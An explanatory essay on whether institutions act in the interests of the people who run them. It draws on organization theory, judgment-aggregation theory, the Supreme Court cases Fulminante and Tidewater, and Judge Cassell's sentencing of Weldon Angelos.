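# Do Institutions Act in the Interests of the People Who Run Them?

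## What it means for a system to serve the people who run it

Courts, government departments and companies consist of people, yet they often do things that most of those people would not choose. Philosophers, economists and students of organizations have each worked on part of the explanation. In an invented but ordinary example, five clerks and a manager work in a town's housing office. Applicants must prove their address with a household bill in their own name, no more than 90 days old. A widow applies, but all her bills are still in her husband's name. The clerk who opens her file believes her, and so would the rest of the staff. But the office's software blocks any file without the bill, the town council wrote the requirement into its regulations years ago, and nobody in the office has the authority to waive it. Two weeks later the widow is refused a flat, although nobody in the office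 wanted that or made a mistake.

A *system* is an organization, or an organization together with its software, that produces decisions and effects no single member produces alone, such as the housing office with its case software. Its *human components* are the people whose work is part of how it acts: the clerks and the manager here, judges, engineers or soldiers elsewhere. The term sounds cold, but it helps separate a person's role in the system from what that person thinks of it. A *system action* is something the system does to the world, such as sending a refusal letter, imposing a prison sentence, issuing a debt notice or ranking posts. In the widow's case, the clerk sealed the envelope, but refusing her was the office's action.

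*Interests* covers both a person's material welfare and her considered wishes about outcomes, which exclude passing wishes such as a tired clerk's wish that every applicant would go away. Welfare and wishes can conflict. Suppose a clerk disagrees with her office's refusals, but they lead to appeals that bring her paid overtime. Each refusal then improves her welfare but goes against her wishes, so it would be misleading to say that the office acts for or against her interests without specifying which ones.

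### Can an office act at all?

The philosophers List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents over and above their individual members, partly because majority votes on linked questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. This is a strong claim about what exists, and a weaker one is enough for most purposes. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper about whose goals artificial intelligence should serve, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. By this definition, a business can be an agent, and so can a robot while it is working, but not while someone is melting it down for scrap.

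By that standard, the housing office usually qualifies. Its rule is a better guide than the clerks' opinions to what will happen to the next applicant without a bill. But if the queue moved slowly on Thursdays because one clerk likes to chat, the office's goals would not help explain the delay.

An opposing view holds that only individuals act. Somebody wrote the regulation, somebody configured the software and somebody sealed the envelope, and the institution is not a further agent alongside them. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) quotes a line from the philosopher Niko Kolodny that comes close to this view, in which the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people". Kolodny's own claim is narrower. He holds that an individual can be the inferior of another person but not of a collective body, so a complaint about inferiority has to be about relations with particular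 officials.

The individualist view is useful in practice because it stops officials from blaming the office for their own actions. It has more trouble explaining why the widow would get the same letter if the town replaced all six members of staff. An individualist can answer that the letter resulted from choices made by the councillors and programmers, some of whom may have retired or died. But then the people whose choices explain the action are mostly not the people carrying it out, which is the gap under discussion. Both camps can compare what happened to the widow with what the six would have chosen, so their disagreement matters more for deciding whom to blame.

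### Operators, owners and everyone else

Neither the councillors who made the bill rule nor the voters who elected them work in the housing office. They are roughly like a company's shareholders, in that they set the office's purposes or own it without doing its daily work. The widow is one of the *affected people*, those the system acts on. One person can hold several of these positions. A clerk may also vote in council elections and rent a council flat, but her interest as a tenant is still separate from her interest as a clerk.

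Korinek and Balwit distinguish two senses of AI alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what people want. In *direct alignment*, the system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator. In *social alignment*, its goals also take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. They imagine that Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, finds that it has greatly increased political polarization, and changes nothing. The model achieved the goal Mark gave it, so the failure is one of social alignment.

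"Operator" in their usage means whoever creates, operates and controls the system, though they acknowledge in a footnote that different entities could do each of these. In a large company, different people nearly always do. If shareholders, a chief executive and three hundred engineers took Mark's place, "the operator's goals" would no longer refer to one set of goals. The engineers could dislike the polarization while the shareholders were content with it, and the model could still count as directly aligned. The engineers' goals are distinct from both the company's goals and the public's welfare.

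Economists have mostly studied whether an organization's members serve it, whereas this report asks whether the organization's actions serve its members. In principal-agent theory, a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* whose goals differ from her own and whose conduct she cannot fully observe. The theorist looks for a contract whose rewards and penalties will lead the agent to act in the principal's interest. Korinek and Balwit name Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 work as among the most influential on the subject. In the housing office, the council is the principal and the clerks are the agents, and the standard worries are that the clerks will go home early or waive the bill for their friends. Solving this problem can mean that the organization fails to serve its members, because if the council solved it completely, the clerks' opinions would make no difference in the office.

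Few principals would want quite that. Korinek and Balwit, crediting the sociologist Max Weber, stress that delegation is useful only if the agent has some freedom of action, since otherwise her better knowledge is wasted. The same freedom lets an agent with different goals do damage. It is also how a clerk's judgment affects what the office does. If clerks may accept "other credible proof of address", the widow gets her flat, but somebody's undeserving cousin might get one too.

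A system should not always do what its staff want. A housing office that served its clerks perfectly might open only from ten until noon, which would make it harder for applicants to get help.

### Agreement and sensitivity

*Agreement* is the share of a system's human components who would choose the action it takes. For the widow's refusal, it is zero out of six. *Sensitivity* is whether the action would change if the human components' interests or judgments changed. An honest survey could measure agreement. Sensitivity is harder to establish because it concerns circumstances that may never arise. One has to look for occasions when the staff changed their minds, or trace how a change of mind could affect the decision.

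A system can do what the people who run it think is right and still not adjust when their views change. Suppose housing software puts families with a child under five at the top of the waiting list, and all six members of staff think this is right. If all six came to believe that elderly applicants should go first, the software would still put the families first.

The office's five clerks decide for themselves, by vote, which afternoon to close to the public. Two choose Monday, while Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday get one vote each, so the office closes on Monday. Three of the five wanted a different day, so agreement is 40 per cent. But if one of the Monday voters had preferred Friday, Friday would have won with two votes.

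It matters how many people have to change their minds to change the outcome. If all five clerks had voted for Monday, no single clerk could have changed the outcome, but three together could have. Direction matters too, because sensitivity to people's wishes is worth having only when the action moves the way they would want. A spiteful manager who always closed the office on the afternoon the clerks liked least would be extremely sensitive to their wishes but of no use to them.

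Pettit's political philosophy already contains this last requirement, and the notion of sensitivity comes from it. He works in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its central example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still not free, because he can do so only as long as the master allows it. In Pettit's modern version, a boss could fire an employee for speaking out about the government, but lets her speak at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she can speak only with the boss's permission.

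*The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (Pettit 2006), a reply to the philosopher Christopher McMahon, states the exact condition. McMahon had taken republicans to accept government interference so long as it tracks the common "avowable" interests of citizens, meaning those they are disposed to avow, whether or not they ought to. Pettit replied that the interference must be "forced to track" those interests, because tracking "could occur fortuitously". His model is the sailors who keep Ulysses tied to the mast, restraining him but under his control. The waiting-list rule is a case of fortuitous tracking, because it matches what the clerks want but nothing forces it to.

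Applying this to staff stretches it, because Pettit is concerned with people subject to power, and the clerks, though subject to their manager, also help exercise the office's power over others. "Forced" is also a stricter requirement than sensitivity as defined above. Suppose the manager could waive the bill and, out of respect for her clerks, always took their advice. The office's action would change whenever their judgment did, so it would count as sensitive, but her successor could immediately stop asking them. For Pettit, a powerful person's goodwill does not remove domination, however reliable it is. He does not require every check to be a legal one, though, and allows that social norms or the threat of ostracism can be enough to restrain the powerful in some cases. A manager who would lose the respect of the whole building by ignoring her clerks is under some constraint, even if it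 is unwritten.

Republicans disagree about what makes power arbitrary. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) sets out three candidate tests and raises objections to each. For Frank Lovett, power is arbitrary insofar as it is unconstrained. Pettit's early test was whether something forces the power to track the interests of those subject to it, and his later one is whether those people control it. The choice of test seems to matter in the housing office. Its staff are about as constrained as they could be when they apply the bill rule, so on Lovett's test there is little that is arbitrary in how they treat the widow. Yet neither she nor the clerks have any control over the rule, and tight rules can remove discretion from sympathetic officials as well as capricious ones.

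### Why people stay

Clerks who dislike what their office does may still come to work because they get enough in return. This classic explanation comes from Chester Barnard, a telephone company president who wrote *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), and Herbert Simon, who built on Barnard's work in *Administrative Behavior*. Mano (1994) compares the two in *The Differences between Barnard's and Simon's Concepts of Organization Equilibrium*. In both accounts, people contribute work to an organization in exchange for inducements, such as money, standing or companionship, and stay as long as they value the inducements more than what they give up. Economists now call this condition a *participation constraint*, meaning that each person must find staying in the system at least as good as leaving it.

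The condition does not require anyone to approve of what the organization does. In a passage that Mano quotes, Simon distinguishes people who value the organization's goal itself, such as church members, from people whose rewards rise with its size and growth, such as stockholders. Most wage earners belong to neither group, since their rewards are not closely tied to how the organization fares. A housing clerk can work on those terms for thirty years without believing in the bill rule.

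Mano thinks that Simon misread Barnard. In Simon's version, an organization survives if the contributions it receives are enough to provide the inducements it offers. Barnard emphasized the surplus that cooperation itself creates, without which there is not enough to distribute. Although neither man seems to have been pursuing the point, this difference implies that an organization with a large surplus can induce people to take part in things they object to, while one that can barely sustain itself cannot.

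Suppose ten officials each earn 100, and the best alternative open to each is worth 70. All ten oppose something the system does, and taking part in it costs each of them the equivalent of 20 in pay. Staying is therefore worth 100 − 20 = 80, more than the alternative, so nobody leaves. The participation constraint holds for each official with 10 to spare, even though agreement is zero out of ten and their combined cost is 200. The table gives results for other numbers.

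| Situation | Pay | Cost of taking part | Value of staying | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 80 | 70 | All stay |
| The cost rises | 100 | 35 | 65 | 70 | All leave |
| The cost rises and the alternative falls | 100 | 35 | 65 | 50 | All stay |
| New officials who mind less | 100 | 10 | 90 | 70 | All stay |

The officials leave once the cost to each of them passes 30. At 35, the system can keep them by paying each 5 more, or 50 in all, or by changing the action. If it cannot find substitutes, the people in charge will give up the action if they value it at only 40, and pay if they value it at 60. So the threat of departure can make a system sensitive to its staff, but the system will not change the action if the people in charge value it at more than the extra pay.

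When the officials' alternative falls to 50, their breaking point rises from 30 to 50. They object to the action exactly as much as before, but now they stay because the job market has slumped. At the original cost of 20, they would have stayed either way, with 30 to spare instead of 10. Pettit made a related point in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, recalling that Thomas Jefferson did not want industry in North America because factory owners could bully workers who had nowhere acceptable to go.

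In the last row, the original ten have left, and their replacements count the same action as a cost of 10. They stay, and would still stay if their pay fell to 80. This is *replaceability*, or how easily a system can continue with someone or something else in a person's place. The departures changed the staff but not the action. Agreement is still zero, since the newcomers would also rather the action stopped. If the system had recruited people who liked the action, agreement would have risen from zero to ten out of ten without any change in what the system did.

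A system can also bring its staff into agreement without replacing them. Barnard, as Mano reports, thought that organizations sometimes persuade their members to want different things, and Korinek and Balwit describe managers and military leaders who "inspire" their subordinates as reprogramming them, in a sense. High agreement among current staff is therefore weak evidence that a system acts on what its staff want, because they may have adopted the system's goals, or those who objected may have left.

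The example also assumes that an official who leaves escapes the whole loss of 35, which makes the constraint look stronger than it is. Leaving spares her the unpleasantness of taking part, but her distress at the outcome continues whether she is there or not. If taking part accounts for 10 of the 35 and the outcome for 25, staying is still worth 65 but leaving is worth only 70 − 25 = 45, so she stays. The more her objection concerns the outcome rather than her own part in it, the less she gains by resigning, unless her resignation would help to stop it.

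### Voice and exit

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman gave the two responses open to a dissatisfied member their standard names, *exit* for leaving and *voice* for complaining or otherwise trying to change the system from within. According to Mano, Simon and his co-author James March had already distinguished the point at which an employee starts to talk about her dissatisfaction from the point at which she leaves. The ten officials at the start of the example, who are unhappy but still better off staying, could easily be between those two points.

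The participation constraint does not show one difficulty with voice, which is that each official may wait for somebody else to complain. Suppose a formal complaint would certainly end the action, but whoever made it would lose 30 in time, risk and favour. The ten officials would gain 200 together, but only 20 each, so on a narrow calculation none of them would complain alone. If they shared the burden equally, each would lose 3 to gain 20, and one purpose of unions and joint letters is to make that sharing possible. The narrow calculation is probably too bleak, since Hirschman observed that people often experience striving for a public cause much less as a burden than as the next best thing to achieving it.

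Exit also affects how effective voice is. An official who threatens to resign at the starting point is bluffing, because she would lose 10 by leaving. When the cost rises to 35, she means it. When her best alternative then drops to 50, she is bluffing again, and her superiors may well know it. Even a sincere threat achieves little if ten people who mind less have already applied for the job. Any claim that institutions behave better because they rely on people has to account for how often such replacements are available.

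## A court that reversed a conviction most of its judges would have upheld

The housing clerks could not change the rule they applied, but the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court have no superiors to overrule them on the Constitution, and their votes alone decide a case. Yet the court can reach a result that most of its members think legally wrong, as it did in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991).

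In September 1982 somebody murdered Oreste Fulminante's eleven-year-old stepdaughter in Arizona. The police suspected him but had too little evidence to charge him, and he later went to a federal prison in New York for a firearms offence. Another inmate, Anthony Sarivola, was a paid FBI informant posing as an organized crime figure. Sarivola said he knew that other prisoners were treating Fulminante roughly because of a rumour that he had killed a child, and offered to protect him if he told the truth. Fulminante confessed. After his release he allegedly confessed again, to Sarivola's fiancée. An Arizona jury heard about both confessions and convicted him, and the trial judge sentenced him to death.

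The Arizona Supreme Court held that the prison confession was coerced and ordered a new trial without it. The state appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide three questions: whether the confession was coerced, whether using a coerced confession can ever be *harmless error*, and whether it was harmless in this case. An error is harmless if the prosecution proves beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not contribute to the conviction. Fulminante would get his new trial only if the confession was coerced and the error was not harmless, either because such errors never are or because this one was not.

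| Justice | Coerced? | Can such an error ever be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result on the justice's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Marshall | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Blackmun | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
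| O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands |
| Souter | No | Yes | No answer | Conviction stands |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | Conviction stands, 5–4 |

Justice White wrote for five justices that the question of coercion was close, but that a credible threat of violence was enough to establish it. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied for the other four that Fulminante had formally agreed before trial that he had never shown fear of other inmates or asked for protection.

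Rehnquist wrote for the majority that admitting a coerced confession can be a harmless error. He distinguished mistakes in presenting evidence, whose effect a court can weigh against the other evidence, from defects such as a biased judge, which affect the whole trial. White and three other justices disagreed because they thought nobody could know how much weight a jury had given a confession, and that the ban on coercion protects more than the accuracy of verdicts.

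White regained a majority on whether the error in this case was harmless, because Kennedy joined him. The prosecutor had admitted to the jury that the circumstantial evidence was "a little short" of proof, and without the first confession the jurors might not have believed the second. Rehnquist, O'Connor and Scalia thought the second confession made the first unnecessary. Souter took no position on the question, which he did not need to reach because he saw no coercion.

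The Court held that the confession was coerced, that such an error can be harmless, and that this one was not. Those answers entitled Fulminante to a new trial, so the Court left Arizona's reversal of the conviction in place. But no justice agreed with all three answers, and five of the nine would have upheld the conviction based on their own views of the whole case, since four believed there had been no error and Scalia believed the error was harmless.

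### Why Kennedy voted for a new trial

If Kennedy had voted according to his own view that the confession was not coerced, the Court would have restored the conviction by five votes to four. Instead he accepted the holding of five colleagues that it was coerced, and concluded that its use had done harm. Apart perhaps from a videotape of the crime, he wrote, it would be hard to find evidence more damaging to a plea of innocence. He explained that he wanted to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. If he had reached the same conclusions but still voted to uphold the conviction, the Court would have restored a death sentence even though one majority held that the confession was coerced and another that its use had done harm.

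White and the three justices who sided with him had also accepted a holding they disagreed with. They had argued that the error could never be harmless, and after losing that argument they assessed whether it was harmless in this case. They still reached the result they wanted, whereas accepting a holding he disagreed with led Kennedy to reverse a conviction he would otherwise have upheld.

*Deciding Together*, a paper on courts with several judges, rejects the common view that a judge on a panel should decide as if she were alone, arguing that it confuses the aims of an institution with the aims of the people in it. Kennedy was wrong by the common view's standard, but he seems to have seen the difference. He had one opinion about Fulminante's confession and another about what a judge should do once his colleagues have settled a point against him. Four of the nine justices agreed with the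 Court's action if only their views of the case count, and five did if Kennedy's view of his role counts too. The justices' material welfare was not at stake either way.

The Court's decision certainly depended on its members' views. If Scalia had found the confession voluntary, he would still have wanted the conviction to stand. But a majority would then have rejected the claim of coercion, and the Court would have upheld the conviction. The Court's decision could therefore change without any justice changing his or her mind about whether the conviction should stand.

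### The opposite method in *Tidewater*

Forty-two years earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had counted votes the other way in *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949). The case concerned a law that let citizens of the District of Columbia sue citizens of the states in ordinary federal courts. Article III of the Constitution extends those courts' power to disputes "between citizens of different States", and in 1804 the Court had interpreted similar wording in a statute and held that the District was not a state.

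Justice Jackson and two colleagues agreed that it was not, but thought Congress could pass the law under its separate Article I power to legislate for the District. Justice Rutledge, joined by Justice Murphy, thought the 1804 decision mistaken and strongly rejected Jackson's reasoning, but still voted with Jackson to uphold the law. The other four justices dissented, and they had to reject both grounds because either would have been enough to save the law.

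| Justices | Does the District count as a state? | Is the Article I power enough? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Four dissenters | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 7–2 | No, 6–3 | Yes, 5–4 |

The Court upheld the law although majorities rejected each reason for doing so. Unlike in *Fulminante*, five justices got the result they thought correct, but no majority agreed on why it was correct. A lower court deciding whether Congress could use Article I in the same way for another group would have found six justices against the idea.

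Rutledge could have done what Kennedy later did. That would have meant accepting the seven-justice majority's reading of the word "State", asking only whether Article I was enough, and voting to strike the law down. He even wrote that it would be better to keep following the error of 1804 than to adopt Jackson's approach. But he voted to uphold the law, as his own reading of "State" required.

### The doctrinal paradox

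Kornhauser and Sager (1986), two law professors at New York University, complained that theories of judging ignored how appeals courts decide as groups. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager 1993) examined what they called the *doctrinal paradox*, in which counting the judges' votes on the outcome can give a different answer from counting their votes on each issue and combining the results.

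Their standard example is a breach-of-contract case before three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a court that adopted all three majority answers would hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he was not liable for breaking it. *Tidewater* raises the same problem, except that either of two reasons would be enough, whereas the contract case requires both.

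### The impossibility theorem

A natural response is to look for a better voting rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet a short list of demands. They consider a group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate propositions, together with the claims that both are true and that not both are true. Each member's answers are *complete* (she accepts every proposition or its negation), *consistent* (she never accepts a proposition and its negation) and *deductively closed* (she accepts whatever follows from what she already accepts). The group's answers must meet the same standards. The voting rule must also satisfy three conditions:

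- *Universal domain*: it works whatever combination of rational views the members hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The contract case shows why three people cannot satisfy all these conditions. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a valid contract and a breach. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach, which implies the valid contract it rejected.

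The same argument applies to larger odd-numbered groups. Extra members can join in pairs, one accepting both the contract and the breach and the other accepting neither, so the three claims still have equal support. In an even-numbered group, the problem arises when members split evenly between "both" and "not both", because the court must then accept these two contradictory claims together or accept neither.

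The theorem applies to simple majorities, two-thirds rules and many others. It implies that any rule meeting the conditions will fail for some possible pattern of views, not that every vote will end in contradiction. Systematicity is the condition most open to question, as List and Pettit acknowledge, because a court may have good reason to treat a conclusion differently from the grounds for it.

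### How often it happens

If three judges each decided the two contract questions by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 equally likely patterns of votes, or about 9 per cent, would produce the paradox. With nine judges, the figure would be about 20 per cent. Real judges' views tend to be correlated, which should make the paradox rarer.

This inconsistency cannot arise if an odd number of judges can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all to one side of those who answer no. The majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, and because her answers are consistent, so are the court's. The justices in *Fulminante* cannot be lined up this way. Scalia sided with White's four on coercion but not on harm, while Kennedy sided with them on harm but not on coercion, so no single order separates yes from no on both questions.

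Evidence from actual courts is thin. The law professor David Cohen identified eleven Supreme Court decisions before 2010 with a paradox related to the doctrinal paradox, in which the Court accepts that a precedent is good law and applies, but does not uphold it. Eleven is a small number for a court with such a long history, but it doesn't measure how common the doctrinal paradox itself is. Judges can also hide a paradox by leaving questions unanswered. If Kennedy had stopped after finding no coercion, as he was entitled to, nobody would have known that a majority rejected harmlessness.

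### The ways out and their costs

A court can vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, as happened in *Fulminante*. This gives up systematicity, because the members' votes on the conclusion no longer count. The result can override every member, not just a bare majority. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy the guard if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these, so all three conditions pass by two votes to one, and the employees give up a pay rise that all three wanted to keep.

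Voting on reasons also requires agreement about which questions are reasons and which are conclusions. One person may infer that a sacrifice is worthwhile because the danger is serious, while another may doubt the danger because she is sure the sacrifice is not worthwhile. Voting on reasons also gives people an incentive to misstate their views. Scalia could have got the result he favoured by calling the confession voluntary, but he honestly answered that it was coerced, which helped to defeat that result.

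Voting on results removes that particular temptation and produces the outcome most of the judges favor. But it can leave the court without reasons that a majority accepts, as it did in *Tidewater*, and this matters more when other courts have to follow the decision.

A court could also avoid inconsistency by giving up equal treatment of its members. If the chief justice's answers always counted as the court's, the court would be as consistent as he was, but the other eight justices would only be advisers. A milder version would let him decide only when a paradox arose. Rehnquist would then have decided *Fulminante*, and the conviction would have stood.

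The remaining options are less useful to a court. The judges could discuss the case until their views converge, but that may not happen, and somebody would still have to decide the case. They could also accept only propositions with very large majorities. List and Pettit report that the majority needed to guarantee consistency depends on the number of linked propositions. With four propositions (the three questions in *Fulminante* and the conclusion), it must exceed three-quarters, which means at least seven of nine justices. None of the answers in *Fulminante* had more than five votes, so the Court would have decided nothing under this rule.

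Kornhauser and Sager do not think that either reasons or results should always have priority. They object that a voting method chosen without deliberation can decide a case that should be decided on its merits. They propose a "metavote", in which the judges discuss and vote on the method itself, considering, among other things, whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and how serious the consequences are. This would at least make the choice explicit. But the judges would often know which method favoured which side, so some might vote for the method that gave them the result they wanted.

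### Does a court owe people consistent reasons?

The case for voting on reasons is that a court has to answer to people outside it. List and Pettit argue that groups which must justify themselves, to their own members or to outsiders, need to decide by general principles rather than case by case. Fulminante was entitled to know whether the state had coerced his confession and whether that had affected his trial. If the Court had answered yes to both and then let the execution go ahead, it could not have given him a reason consistent with its findings. Later defendants would not have known whether to rely on the findings or the result.

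An opponent can reply that no justice accepted all of the Court's reasons in *Fulminante*, even though the reasons were consistent with one another. The result also depended on how the Court divided the case. If it had asked only whether the trial contained an error serious enough to require a new trial, it would have answered no by five votes to four. But that single vote would not have given lawyers a majority answer to each of the three questions, with a written argument they could use or attack in the next case.

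This defence is much weaker for a group whose decision affects only its own members. The three employees owe nobody an explanation for keeping their pay rise, and making them give it up for consistency would be perverse. An appeals court, however, sets rules for other people. In *Fulminante*, the consequences also favoured Kennedy's choice, because a new trial still allowed Arizona to seek a conviction without the prison confession, whereas nobody could have undone an execution.

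## A judge who had to impose a sentence he called unjust

In *Fulminante*, Justice Kennedy gave way to his colleagues' votes. A trial judge sentences alone, but Congress can settle most of the sentence before the case reaches him. On 16 November 2004 Paul Cassell, a federal trial judge in Utah, sent a 24-year-old first offender named Weldon Angelos to prison for 55 years and a day. In his written opinion, *U.S. v. Angelos* (2004), he called it "unjust, cruel, and even irrational" to imprison Angelos for effectively the rest of his life.

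### How three gun counts became 55 years

Angelos ran a hip hop label in Salt Lake City and sold marijuana. In May and June 2002 he made three sales to a government informant, each of eight ounces for $350. At the first, the informant saw a pistol by the centre console of Angelos's car. At the second, Angelos lifted his trouser leg to show it in an ankle holster. There was no direct evidence of a gun at the third. When police searched his apartment, they found three handguns, two of them in a locked safe. He had not fired a gun or threatened anyone with one.

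A federal statute, section 924(c), adds prison time for possessing a gun in connection with drug dealing. In 2004 it required at least five years for a first conviction and 25 for each "second or subsequent" one, and the terms had to run one after another. The jury convicted Angelos on three gun counts, two for the sales and one for the guns at home, so the minimum for those counts was 55 years (5 + 25 + 25). The sentence for his 13 other offences was added to that.

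Most lower courts had read "second or subsequent" the way it sounds, as describing someone who goes to prison, comes out and offends again. In 1993 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a second count in the same trial was enough. Lawyers call the result *count stacking*. The original law, which Congress proposed and passed in a single day in 1968, was much milder. By Cassell's reckoning, it would have let him add three years for Angelos's guns.

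Cassell's best evidence that 55 years was too much came from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the expert agency that Congress created to write sentencing guidelines for federal judges. If prosecutors had left out the gun counts, the guidelines' own increase for guns would have added at most 24 months, compared with the 660 that the statute added. Cassell also compared the total of 738 months that prosecutors wanted with the longest sentences the guidelines recommended for first offenders who had committed other crimes.

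| Crime | One offence (months) | Three offences (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hijacking | 293 | 405 |
| Second-degree murder | 168 | 235 |
| Kidnapping | 151 | 210 |
| Rape of a ten-year-old | 135 | 188 |
| Shooting someone while selling marijuana | 146 | 813 |

The comparison slightly favours Angelos, because only the last row includes gun counts, and a hijacker or kidnapper who carried a gun could have faced them too. The prosecutors objected that Angelos had three gun convictions and should be compared with three-time offenders, so Cassell added the second column. They conceded that murder and rape were worse than anything Angelos had done. Earlier the same day, Cassell had sentenced a man to just under 22 years, the term the prosecution recommended, for beating a 68-year-old woman to death with a log.

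He had also written to the twelve jurors, over the prosecution's objection, to ask what sentence they thought right. Nine answered, suggesting sentences from 5 to 50 years, with an average of about 18 and a median of 15. Cassell said none came close to the 61½ years the prosecution sought, although the highest was not far below the sentence he finally imposed.

### Why he imposed it

Angelos argued that the statute was irrational because it punished him more harshly than people who had done far worse. Cassell agreed that it was, but a court has to uphold a penalty of this kind if anyone can think of a plausible reason for it. Congress could have believed that the threat of extra decades would make drug dealers leave their guns at home. Cassell thought research on prisons gave that belief some support, though no study had examined this law. He doubted that spending about $1.3 million to lock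 up one man was a good way to prevent crime, but said the choice belonged to Congress.

Angelos's other argument, that the sentence was cruel and unusual punishment, came closer to succeeding. Twenty-nine former federal judges and prosecutors supported him, including John Martin, who had left the bench in New York the year before, partly in protest at Congress's restrictions on sentencing. Cassell applied three tests from a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Kennedy. He compared the sentence with the gravity of the crime, with federal penalties for other crimes and with state penalties, and found that Angelos would have received a shorter sentence in all fifty states. He concluded that the sentence was unconstitutional under these tests. But in 1982 the Supreme Court had upheld a 40-year sentence for nine ounces of marijuana, and Angelos had sold at least sixteen. Cassell thought later decisions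 had cast doubt on that precedent without overruling it, so he had to follow it.

Cassell used the discretion the law left him. The guidelines recommended at least six and a half years for the 13 other offences, but he had already held in an earlier case that they did not bind him in cases like this one, so he gave Angelos one day for those offences. His opinion could therefore affect the sentence, but not reduce it below 55 years. A judge who thought 55 years too lenient could have added more, because a mandatory minimum prevents only lighter sentences.

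Fear for his job does not explain why he complied. Federal judges serve for life and Congress cannot cut their pay, so his job and income were safe either way. Stepping aside would not have helped Angelos either, because the next judge would have faced the same statute and precedent. In January 2006 the 10th Circuit Court of Appeals (2006) upheld the sentence. That December the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Justice Department had urged in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. *Angelos sentence unjust* (2006), an editorial in the local Deseret News, said that Angelos deserved prison but that the system tied judges' hands.

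Cassell's remaining option was to speak out. He wrote that he was legally obliged to impose the sentence and "ethically obligated" to report the injustice to people who could correct it. He asked the President to cut the sentence to no more than 18 years, the jurors' average, and asked Congress to limit the 25-year terms to people with an earlier conviction for a serious offence. Speaking in 2006 for the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, he asked Congress to repeal "irrational" mandatory minimums more generally.

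He left the bench in 2007 to teach law and represent crime victims, and he complained about judges' pay in his resignation letter. He does not seem to have left because of Angelos, though he wrote to President Obama about the case in 2016. Neither Obama nor his predecessor commuted the sentence. Angelos got out in 2016, after serving about twelve years, because a court shortened his term with the prosecutors' agreement. President Trump pardoned him in December 2020.

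### Was Cassell typical?

The judge said he had rarely imposed a sentence like this one. In two and a half years he had sentenced several hundred people, and he thought most of the sentences were "tough but fair". A few had seemed excessive to him, but still within reason.

The only broad evidence about other judges is a survey that the Sentencing Commission ran from January to March 2010. According to beSpacific's *Federal Judges Surveyed on Criminal Sentencing*, 639 of the 942 federal trial judges who received it replied, and 62 per cent of them said that mandatory minimums were too high. Depending on the views of those who did not reply, the share of all 942 who thought so could be anywhere from 42 to 74 per cent. The judges who replied had handled 79 per cent of federal sentencings in the previous two fiscal years.

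Their answers depended on the crime. ABA Journal's *Federal Judges Surveyed Dislike Mandatory Minimums for Pot, Crack, Child Porn* reports these shares calling the minimum too high:

- crack cocaine: 76 per cent
- receiving child pornography: 71 per cent
- marijuana: 54 per cent

Most judges thought the minimum sentences for producing and distributing child pornography were appropriate, but a judge could still dislike the result in a particular case. In another appeal, the 10th Circuit Court of Appeals (2006) described a trial judge who imposed the 15-year minimum under the production statute "with regret".

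The 62 per cent figure suggests that Cassell's complaint was common among judges, but it is not the share of sentences they opposed, because a judge who calls a minimum too high in general may still think it right for the defendant in front of her. There is other evidence that the complaint was common. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appendix J* (2011) summarizes testimony by Judge Gregory Presnell of Florida, who objected to crack guidelines built around the mandatory minimums because they led judges to impose sentences they considered unjust. *Statement of Michael Nachmanoff* (2010), testimony by a federal defender, lists Justices Breyer and Kennedy and Chief Justice Rehnquist among the jurists who had criticized such penalties.

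The survey is now sixteen years old. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Research Projects (Organized by Topic)* lists only one later survey of judges, from 2015, and it was about supervised release and probation. Many of the judges who answered in 2010 have since retired, and nobody seems to have asked their successors the same question.

### What has changed since

The Supreme Court reduced the conflict in 2005 by making the sentencing guidelines advisory for every federal judge. Johnson (2009), a defence lawyer, testified that judges no longer had to impose sentences they thought too severe unless a mandatory minimum applied.

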